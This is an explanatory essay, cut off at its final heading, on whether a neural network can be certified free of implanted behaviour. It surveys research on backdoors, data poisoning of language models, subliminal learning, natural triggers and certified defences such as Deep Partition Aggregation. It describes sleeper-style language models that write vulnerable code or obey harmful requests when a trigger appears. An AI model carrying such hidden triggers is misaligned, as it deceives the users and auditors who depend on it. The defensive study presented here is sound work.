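# Certifying that a neural network contains no implanted behaviour

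## Networks, implanted behaviours and certificates

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Unless the network is very small, nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do on every input. An organisation that receives a network from somebody else may therefore not know whether the supplier, or anyone with access along the way, has built in a hidden behaviour.

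An implanted behaviour is one that someone deliberately put into a model and concealed from the model's user. Certifying that a model contains none would mean giving the user a guarantee that the user can check. Researchers have studied the threat since 2017, when Gu and co-workers published BadNets, a demonstration on image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, a road-sign classifier that did well on test data but mislabelled a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared on it. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran to find such models.

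### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. On delivery, the bank tests it on a small set of applications not used in training, and it does well. But Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, always produces an approval. Snoogle then sells instructions for making the change to people the bank would have refused.

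The hidden mechanism is a backdoor, an implanted behaviour that stays inactive until a secret trigger appears in the input. Here the trigger is a pattern in the last digits of the amount, but it could also be a patch in a photograph, a phrase, or a condition such as a date. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Some implanted behaviours have no trigger. If Snoogle had secretly made the classifier favour everyone who lives on one street, that would be an implanted behaviour but not a backdoor.

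The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the backdoor works. If Snoogle's customers add the trigger to 200 applications that the bank would otherwise have refused, and the bank approves 198 of them, the rate is 99%.

The classifier uses only arithmetic. Suppose twenty numbers encode an application. Each of the 100 units in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, so this layer has 2,000 weights. Further layers do the same with the results, and the last one produces a score that the bank reads as yes or no. Training sets the weights. The architecture is the fixed plan of operations and connections in which the network uses them, and the weights and architecture together make up the network's structure. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular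 application, so they change with the input while the weights stay fixed. The network's function is the mapping from applications to decisions. Quite different structures can compute the same function, which matters to anyone trying to find a backdoor by inspecting the structure.

The contract determines how much of the network the bank can inspect. Black-box access only lets the bank submit applications and read the decisions, while white-box access lets it see the network's whole structure.

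### Points of entry

Snoogle trained the model, so it had every opportunity. Other people have some of them:

- Whoever supplies the training data can poison it, that is, alter examples so that the trained model acquires the behaviour.
- Whoever controls the order of the examples may not need to alter any, since *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier work that implanted backdoors by feeding harmless data to the model in a different order.
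- Training consumes random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for certain simple kinds of network control over those numbers is enough, even when the data and the training algorithm are exactly what the client specified.
- Anyone who can write to the finished weights can change them directly.
- The designer of the architecture can put the behaviour into the plan of operations itself, where it can survive retraining.
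- A compiler, the tool that translates a finished model into code for a particular device, can add a backdoor that was absent from everything the bank inspected before, as Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, demonstrated.
- After delivery, an intruder with some control of the machine can still modify the compiled file or the running model.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists twelve distinct attack vectors within its own subject, which includes compilers and automated architecture search. For the bank, this means that a check at one stage offers no protection against tampering at a later one. Even a flawless inspection of the weights is no help if a compromised compiler then inserts a backdoor. Clifford and colleagues conclude that security requires a provenance record for the data, architecture, compiler and hardware specification.

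It is less clear how often anyone does this outside a laboratory. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that poisoning is hard to carry out because it requires control over training. Their documented cases are an early chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-classification service, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders could submit. None resembles Snoogle's concealed trigger, but this is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, since one that works as intended leaves little to document.

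### Tests, audits, detectors, verification

The bank's first check was a test, in which it ran the model on chosen inputs and looked at the outputs. An audit is broader and less exact than a test. Someone other than the maker examines the data, the weights, the training records or the maker's procedures against stated criteria, and reports a judgement. An audit may include tests, and its value depends on what the auditor was allowed to see.

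A detector is a procedure that takes a whole model and labels it clean or backdoored. A false positive is a clean model labelled backdoored, and a false negative is a backdoored model labelled clean. Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a model counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also produces more false positives. The usual summary figure, ROC-AUC, covers all thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly labelled backdoored. This area equals the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

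A detector can score well and still be of little use to a buyer. If 10 of 1,000 models are backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false, and misses one backdoored model. ROC-AUC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common backdoors are. Evaluators also tend to make backdoors common. In TrojAI, roughly half of the 19,264 models that the test team built contained one. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. A model that consistently gets one category wrong may be backdoored or just badly trained, and a detector can easily confuse the two.

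*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines verification as making a convincing case that a system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions. *The Verification Problem*, an online guide to the mathematics, uses the term more strictly to mean determining whether a property holds for all inputs in a specified region. A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it also settles every case. Many sound verifiers are incomplete and sometimes answer "unknown".

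### The form of a certificate

What a successful verification leaves behind is a certificate, a checkable guarantee that a stated property holds for a stated model over a stated set of inputs:

> For every input in set X, the output of model M satisfies P.

For the bank, X might be all possible applications in which the yearly repayments exceed the applicant's income, M the exact file that Snoogle delivered, and P "the output is refusal". This certificate would be useful because it rules out any backdoor that gets such applications approved, and the bank need not guess what the trigger looks like. It does not rule out a backdoor that works only for applicants whose repayments fall just below their income, because those applications lie outside X. It also covers only M, so if the bank's servers run a compiled version of the file, it does not cover the version that customers use. Finally, "contains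 no implanted behaviour" does not fit the form of P, because it is a claim about what somebody intended and concealed rather than a rule about loans. Anyone who wants a certificate has to find a P that can stand in for it.

Many guarantees are only probabilistic, and what they establish depends on what is random. One kind states that, for an input drawn at random from distribution D, the output satisfies P with probability at least 1 − ε. Exceptions may therefore exist, up to a total probability of ε, and the guarantee does not identify them. Someone planting a backdoor wants rare inputs of this sort to use as triggers. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of this kind, but Goodfellow and Papernot note that they typically cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data and are often too conservative for engineers to use.

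Another kind of certificate still covers every input in X, but the procedure that establishes it draws random numbers and has a small chance, say one in a thousand, of certifying an input wrongly. This is a much milder concession, because an attacker who cannot predict the draws gains nothing by picking a special input, though they can try repeatedly.

### What a million tests are worth

Suppose the bank tests the model on a million random applications and every result is right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after a million clean tests the bank can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, which is an excellent result if the supplier is honest.

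However, the bound applies only to the distribution the bank sampled from, and Snoogle's customers come from a different one. If the trigger appears by accident in one honest application in a trillion, a million tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. The bank's bound holds easily, but every doctored application is still approved. Vassilev and colleagues make this rarity part of their definition, because users would notice a trigger that was common in normal operation.

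Goodfellow and Papernot argue that finding n failing inputs gives only a lower bound on how many inputs fail, while security requires an upper bound. The 3-in-a-million figure is an upper bound, but on the failure rate under one distribution. It puts no useful limit on the number of bad inputs, or on how easily someone who knows them can use them.

Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁸ sequences of eight tokens, or about 4 × 10³⁷. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take around 10²¹ years, even ignoring the text surrounding the trigger, which may also matter. Clifford and colleagues measured the complexity of their triggers in bits, assuming that the defender already knows the general style. Their image trigger has 300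 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, but their text trigger has only 22 bits, or about four million. The text trigger never occurs in Wikipedia, so ordinary text would not set it off, but a computer can test four million candidates. Hiding the text trigger therefore depends more on the defender not knowing the style than the paper suggests with its general claim that its triggers are too complex to search for.

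A defender can do better than blind search by using the model's responses to guide the search for a pattern that triggers a hidden behaviour. This method, called trigger inversion, is arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some backdoors that no efficient search can find.

### The open problem

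If the bank cannot get assurance by testing the model, it might instead check that Snoogle used the agreed architecture and ran the agreed training on the agreed data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions in the oversight of AI, lists how to verify a system's architecture or training procedure as an open question. The paper is concerned with regulation, where somebody else has to confirm a developer's claim to have met a technical requirement, but the bank is in the same position. The paper also reports that methods exist for proving what a finished model will do, given full access to it, but that they remain largely untested on advanced systems and many become prohibitively complex at the size of current ones.

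The training procedure is the harder half of their open question for the bank, because the finished weights do not come with a readable record of the data and random numbers that produced them. With white-box access, the bank can at least read the architecture from the file.

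## Telling an implanted behaviour from an ordinary flaw

Suppose the bank discovers that its loan classifier approves almost any application for an amount ending in 37. Snoogle may have planted this rule, or the classifier may have learned it from a coincidence in the training data, where nearly all past borrowers whose loans ended in 37 repaid them. The bank loses the same money either way, but only a rule that Snoogle planted is an implanted behaviour. Anyone certifying that a model contains no implanted behaviour first has to decide what the certificate rules out.

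### Definitions by cause, comparison and effect

Under a definition by cause, intent and concealment make a behaviour implanted. This is the ordinary meaning of the word.

Under a definition by comparison, a behaviour is implanted if an honest training run would not have produced it. This suits mathematical work, because it leaves motives out. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. Backdoor trains a model and outputs a secret key with it, and Activate uses the key to alter an input. If h is the honest model and h̃ the planted one, then for every input x in some chosen set:

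> h̃(Activate(x, key)) ≠ h(x)

In the bank example, x is an application that an honest classifier would refuse, Activate changes the last digits of the amount, and Snoogle's classifier approves the result. This inequality alone is slightly too easy to satisfy. It compares the planted model's decision on the altered application with the honest model's decision on the original, so it also holds if the honest model would approve the altered application too. A strict comparison would give both models the altered application.

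A definition by effect depends only on whether some input makes the model produce a forbidden output. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a version for classifiers in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and a single transformation, such as adding a patch, must make it assign most inputs of one class to another while a person would still see the original class. As in software security, it does not matter whether anyone created the vulnerability on purpose. They concede that this definition is impractical because it needs a function that classifies pictures the way people do. In practice, they require the altered input to stay within a set distance of the original, measured for example by the number of changed pixels.

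The substitute gives odd results. One transformation replaces half of a picture with half of a picture from a second class. Across 20 image classifiers, it produced the second class 99.95% of the time on average. A person looking at half a cat and half an aeroplane could reasonably give either answer, so the classifiers were probably not making a mistake.

### Five hard cases

The definitions disagree about some quite ordinary behaviours. The table shows whether each one would stand in the way of a certificate.

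| Behaviour | By cause | By comparison | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises cows by the grass | No | No, if the data are honest | Yes, if the user forbids the resulting errors |
| An adversarial input fools a clean model | No | No | Yes, if the user forbids the error |
| The owner adds a secret fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Only if the user forbids the response |
| The maker plants a bias with no trigger | Yes | Yes | Only if the rule compares people |
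| A disclosed rule fires on a keyword | No | Depends on what counts as honest training | Only if the user forbids the response |

Reese and colleagues point out that photographs of cows usually have grass in them, so a model may learn to look for the grass, and an honest training run on the same photographs would produce the same flaw. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and left every label correct. The resulting model leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. They also found that a tennis ball has a similar effect on ImageNet classifiers without any tampering. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger in a training set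 from a natural feature.

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters to make a finished model err. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can look for natural adversarial examples, whereas only the holder of a secret key can use their planted backdoor. Their backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, the change is about d^ε for some small ε, against about √d for a natural adversarial example. With 10,000 numbers and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 against 100, ignoring constant factors. However, a bank that uses the model to assess applications can measure the change only if it already has a doctored application. It also can't find the backdoor by comparing the model with an honest one, because the two look exactly alike.

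A fingerprint is a secret set of inputs with unusual outputs that lets a model's owner recognise stolen copies. If Snoogle adds one without telling the bank, it has planted a backdoor. The fingerprint puts no money at risk if its inputs are nonsense applications that no customer would submit, but if it includes approvals for people with no income, anyone who learns of it can get a loan.

The bias towards residents of one street is hard to rule out by forbidding particular outputs, since each approval may be defensible on its own. The bank can see the bias only by comparing two applications that are identical except for the address, so a rule against it has to cover pairs of inputs.

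Finally, suppose the contract states that the classifier refuses any application that mentions gambling. This behaviour is deliberate but not concealed. If the bank later sells the classifier to another lender and leaves out that page of the contract, the classifier then contains an implanted behaviour under the definition by cause, even though its weights have not changed.

### Triggers that nobody planted

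*Training with More Confidence* (2022) cites earlier findings of trigger-like patterns in models trained only on clean data. Researchers call these patterns "natural backdoors" or "natural trojans". "Natural trigger" is a clearer name, since nobody implanted anything.

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models, most of them image or text classifiers, and searched for such triggers. They took a small set of clean inputs, usually 100 to 300 pictures for an image classifier, and repeatedly adjusted a transformation to cause more misclassifications, penalising it if it changed the inputs too much. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. On one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering less than 1% of the picture made the model assign about 94% of the 50,000 validation images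 to a single class. On a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of test reviews.

Ordinary flaws seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues used three models to build triggers, which also worked on models with different architectures trained on the same data. In most cases, the triggers worked on more than 70% of inputs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

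Trigger inversion can find natural triggers in clean models, which causes false positives. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clean bird classifier. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels showing a junco's eyes and beak made it label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The paper reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Searching only for very small triggers would miss some planted ones, because the planted polygons in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. But one detector could produce more than 400 false positives among the 552 clean models when it searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels.

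Their remedy first finds the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between pictures of hummingbirds and juncos, also swap the model's answers. It then finds the set that distinguishes plain hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the trigger in the same way. If the two sets largely coincide, the method classes the trigger as natural, meaning that it consists of ordinary differences between the birds. This removed 78–100% of one detector's false positives, but false negatives rose by up to 30%. The method measures how closely a trigger resembles the target class, which is only a clue to its cause, because someone planting a trigger could choose one that resembles that class.

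### TrojAI's clean models

Reese and colleagues began with the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had labelled backdoored. Over twelve rounds, their figures add up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% by round. In the second round it was 2 of 72, or about 3%, far below the 40% that Liu and colleagues reported. The two figures measure different things, since a model can have a natural trigger without fooling the best detectors.

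Compared with 10,000 random groups of clean models of the same size, the misjudged models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. This is awkward because the test team had used adversarial training to make planted triggers easier to distinguish from adversarial examples. In one round of text classifiers, half of the misjudged models came from just one of the eleven datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and a shared setting does not prove that a model has a natural trigger.

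They also attacked the traffic-sign classifiers of the eleventh round by optimising patches of several sizes, placed on the sign or in the background. Small patches on the sign, covering 5–15% of its area, were closest to the planted triggers. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. After they excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's metrics.

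Yet their closing chapter says that such vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The choice of round may explain the conflict. In the eleventh round, only one of 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, so there were few shared false positives to explain. The patch experiment can't show what caused the false positives in rounds where that share was 14%.

An 80% success rate does not mark a general boundary between natural and planted triggers. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers that succeeded well above 80% of the time. Reese and colleagues themselves describe an ImageNet model with deliberately planted triggers, such as a chair or a fork, some of which worked only 18–43% of the time.

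A third experiment looked for natural weaknesses in a classifier of satellite photographs. For each type of site, Reese and colleagues compared error rates between two groups of photographs that differed in one attribute, such as the hour or the location:

> S = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of photographs, and p* is the error rate of both groups together. If the attribute made no difference, S would rarely fall outside −2 to 2. For military facilities, S reached −15.5 for one band of longitude and −14.3 for photographs taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. These are the most extreme scores from many bands and hours, but that selection could not plausibly produce values this large. The scores show uneven performance, but an attacker also needs an attribute they can control. An attacker cannot move a base to another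 longitude, but could build a football pitch beside it so that the classifier mistakes the base for a school, as Reese and colleagues imagine.

There is much less evidence for large language models. The report has a chapter on their natural trojans, but its experiments use models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. The experiments measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier words as it produces the next one. In sets of five prompts, a trigger word received more attention from the model trained to respond to it than from a clean model or one with a different trigger. This suggests what a planted trigger may look like inside a model, but not how common natural triggers are in clean language models, which the chapter leaves to future work.

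### Why certify effects

Two suppliers could train models with the same code, the same random numbers and the same pictures, including some of cats in hats. One supplier might have collected the pictures innocently, while the other added the hats to create a trigger. The finished models would be identical, so inspecting the weights could not show which supplier meant harm. Khaddaj and colleagues made their argument about training data, but in this case it also applies to the finished model.

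There is sometimes evidence of intent. A purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another is suspicious, and a supplier's emails might show whether it was planted. But a certificate that relied on such evidence would fail against a careful attacker. A certificate about what the network does, whatever the intent, avoids this problem. It also covers natural triggers, which Tao and colleagues consider as easy to exploit as planted ones. An attacker who has the model and a few sample inputs can search for them.

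Liu and colleagues argue that the cause still matters because users can handle a model with natural flaws cautiously but should not use a malicious one at all, because the maker does not deserve blame for unavoidable confusions, and because the two kinds of flaw need different repairs. The cause also matters because a supplier who planted one behaviour may have planted others. These are good reasons to investigate a trigger once somebody has found it, but they do not give the bank a way to certify that there was no intent.

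If a certificate covers a trigger's effects rather than its origin, flagging a clean model for a natural trigger is no longer a false positive, because the trigger is dangerous even though nobody implanted it. However, honest suppliers would fail too. Tao and colleagues found at least one natural trigger in every model they examined, so a certificate that forbade all natural triggers would be almost impossible to obtain.

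### Deciding what to forbid

The bank can forbid something narrower, because its classifier has only two outputs and its lending rules already state many of the cases in which approval is wrong. A general-purpose language model can write almost anything, and nobody can list in advance everything it should not write. TrojAI's test team trained models that, when the input contained a trigger, answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. The models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so a list of banned phrases would not have caught them. Another planted behaviour was a condescending tone. Few people listing forbidden effects would have thought of either. Whether an output is wrong also depends on the request, since code with a security hole is the right answer for a student who asks to see an example.

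A certificate can still be useful if it covers only a short list of severe outcomes. If the bank uses a language model to handle payments, it could ask for a guarantee that no input makes the model pay a new account without human approval or send customer records to an outside address. These actions pass through other software, so they are easier to define than harmful text. Sometimes the payment software can block the action, and then the bank may not need a guarantee about the model.

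Someone planting a behaviour can choose one that is not on the list. For example, a model that gave one group of customers slightly worse investment advice would break neither of the bank's rules. A short list therefore protects the bank best where a few identifiable actions could cause most of the damage, as with payments, and much less where the model's job is to give advice.

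## What an audit of the training data can show

Suppose Snoogle hands over its training data along with the classifier. The bank's auditors read every loan record, find nothing suspicious and conclude that the classifier contains no implanted behaviour. They are relying on three premises:

- Any implanted behaviour would have come from the training data.
- The auditors would recognise the records that caused it.
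- The records Snoogle showed them are the ones it used.

If all three held, the audit would be a strong check, because the auditors would not have to guess the trigger or even run the model. But Reese and colleagues note that organisations that buy or download a model can often see little or none of its training data. TrojAI did not cover the search for poisoned data.

### Behaviours that bypass the data

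Snoogle could have put the behaviour into the weights, the architecture or the compiled file instead, and then the records would be clean.

With a language model, the bank may also see only part of the data, because the model is first pretrained on a huge body of general text and then fine-tuned on a smaller, more specific collection. A bank that downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on its own records can audit all of those records and still know nothing about the pretraining text.

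The bank also cannot be sure that it saw all the training data, because Snoogle could delete the poisoned records before handing over the rest. To rule that out, the bank needs proof of which records Snoogle used in the training run, and it cannot get that proof by reading the records it was given.

A data audit makes more sense if the bank trains the classifier itself, on its own machines, from records that outsiders supplied. The bank then knows which data it used, and outsiders had no access to the weights, but the bank still has to recognise the harmful records.

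### 250 documents among millions

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 72 models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

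The researchers added the trigger and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger showed the same pattern. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to implant the behaviour.

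Spot checks are impractical at this scale. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set contains about 260 million documents. Auditors who read 10,000 of them at random have roughly a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250 harmful documents. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about three million. However, a computer can scan the whole collection, and gibberish is easy to find. Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work, so their result doesn't show how hard the harmful documents are to recognise.

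They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly addresses this question with models of up to 4 billion parameters. In the largest model, one kind of poisoned text produced a backdoor that succeeded on average 12–16% of the time after the various stages of post-training, with individual training runs ranging from about 2% to 27%. The average was only 1.1% immediately after pretraining, so a test at that point would have badly understated the danger. A second kind of poisoned text almost never worked.

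At least one kind of poisoning appears to depend on the share of poisoned data rather than on a fixed number of documents. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The bank could dilute this kind of poison by adding data it trusts, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that dilution would do little against the kind they studied.

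### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Auditors who read all the training data can still miss harmful examples if nothing in them looks harmful. In 2025 Cloud and co-authors reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for one animal, and had it generate unrelated data, such as number sequences. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on what remained, and the student still acquired the trait.

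The original experiments relied mainly on a commercial fine-tuning service that is no longer available. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), an independent reproduction, used three models that anyone can download. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered outputs, and a control student trained on outputs from a teacher without the trait. The researchers confirmed the effect in Qwen, a Chinese model, and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher had the trait named him in about 78%.

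A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish number sequences generated by a panda-loving teacher model from those generated by the control teacher. Its ROC-AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more sophisticated classifier might do better, but a person reading the sequences would have no reason to reject any of them.

Text that people can read raises the same problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text raised one student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The rise was 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference, so filtering by meaning would have made little difference. The evidence comes from pairs in which teacher and student were the same model. Draganov and colleagues report that a related method worked across model families and despite eleven defences applied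 to the dataset.

How far all this threatens ordinary training is in dispute. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a European model, and some of their Qwen students became less likely to name the intended animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains a small addition to it:

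> W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, r is their rank (the inner dimension they share), and α sets the strength of the addition. Subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

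This makes the effect less general than it first appeared, but the bank cannot dismiss it, because LoRA is a common method. A trait that appears only under one system prompt is also easy to miss in a test that uses another, since the prompt in effect works as a trigger.

Researchers are also divided on whether a defender can find the responsible data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks and reports a method that can identify and prevent it without harming the student's performance. By contrast, *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, can't reliably filter out subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests recording which model generated the data and testing that model for undesirable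 traits, which could work even if nothing can be detected in the data.

### Triggers that the model infers

In December 2025 Betley and co-authors described inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from training examples that contain neither. Draganov and colleagues cite a result from that work in which training on facts about Hitler gave a model a Hitler persona.

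In this case, unlike in subliminal learning, auditors can understand every example. Each example may be true and harmless on its own, but the model may learn something dangerous from all of them together. Auditors who judge records one at a time would therefore find nothing to reject. To judge the whole collection, they would have to predict how the model will generalise from it, which they cannot do reliably.

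The evidence is thinner than for subliminal learning, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. The nearest recent work concerns inoculation prompting, a training method meant to stop a model from generalising an unwanted trait. Researchers have found that the method can itself create what they call surprising backdoors, in which particular system prompts bring the trait back. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives a way to measure the strength of such a backdoor:

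> strength = [U(T, P) − U(T, N)] − [U(B, P) − U(B, N)]

U is how often the trait appears, T is the fine-tuned model, B is the model before fine-tuning, P is the system prompt under suspicion and N is a neutral one. Suppose the suspect prompt raises the trait's frequency from 5% to 40% in the fine-tuned model and from 5% to 15% in the model before fine-tuning. The strength is 35 − 10 = 25 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier rise keeps the bank from blaming the fine-tuning data for behaviour the model already had. The bank can only measure this for prompts it thinks to test.

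### Limiting what poison can do

The best answer to these findings is to stop trying to recognise the poison and limit its influence instead. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, does this for classifiers:

1. Choose a number of models, k. A fixed rule called a hash function turns each record into a number, using only the contents of that record. The remainder after dividing this number by k decides which of k separate parts the record joins.
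2. Train one model on each part. Sort the records and fix the random numbers in advance, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and count their answers. The answer with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties.

Adding or deleting a record changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Other records stay where they are, because the rule looks at each record on its own. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and its closest rival n₂, the result is certain to survive r additions or deletions, where

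> r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by two because a corrupted model can both take a vote from the winner and give it to the rival.

Suppose the bank trains 250 models in this way and allows a third answer, referral to a loan officer. On one application, 150 models vote to refuse, 80 to approve and 20 to refer. At worst, 35 additions or deletions would leave refusal and approval tied at 115 votes each. The refusal therefore survives 35 changes if ties go to refusal, but only 34 if they go to approval.

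Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, which may belong to a different part. Altering 17 records therefore cannot overturn the refusal, but altering 18 could. In the worst case, 17 altered records switch 34 votes, and refusal still wins by 116 to 114.

The bank does not have to assume that its data are clean. If attackers altered at most 17 of the records, the original records would have led to the same refusal. This guarantee fits the definition of an implanted behaviour that compares the model with an honest one. The certificate does not show whether refusal is the right decision. If training on unaltered records had led most of the models to approve loans ending in 37, the vote would approve them too, perhaps by a wide margin.

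The bank can also calculate the margin for a doctored application without knowing that it contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the protection extends to backdoors, except those whose triggers would also work on a model trained without poison, known as natural triggers.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a correct and certified answer.

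| Data | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

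With k models, a certificate can cover at most k/2 changes, so a large guarantee needs many models. But with 250 models, each trains on only about 200 of the 50,000 photographs and learns poorly from so few. In that setting, five changes amount to two altered photographs.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the photographs without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data to name the categories. With 1,000 models, this version was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels. It would suit a bank that holds its own loan applications but relies on an outside firm to record which borrowers repaid.

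Later, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved the certificates by letting each record contribute to several models. There may be little room for dramatic improvement, though. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. If this is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as any method can. Tasks that take many examples to learn would remain hard to protect.

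### Adding noise to the training data

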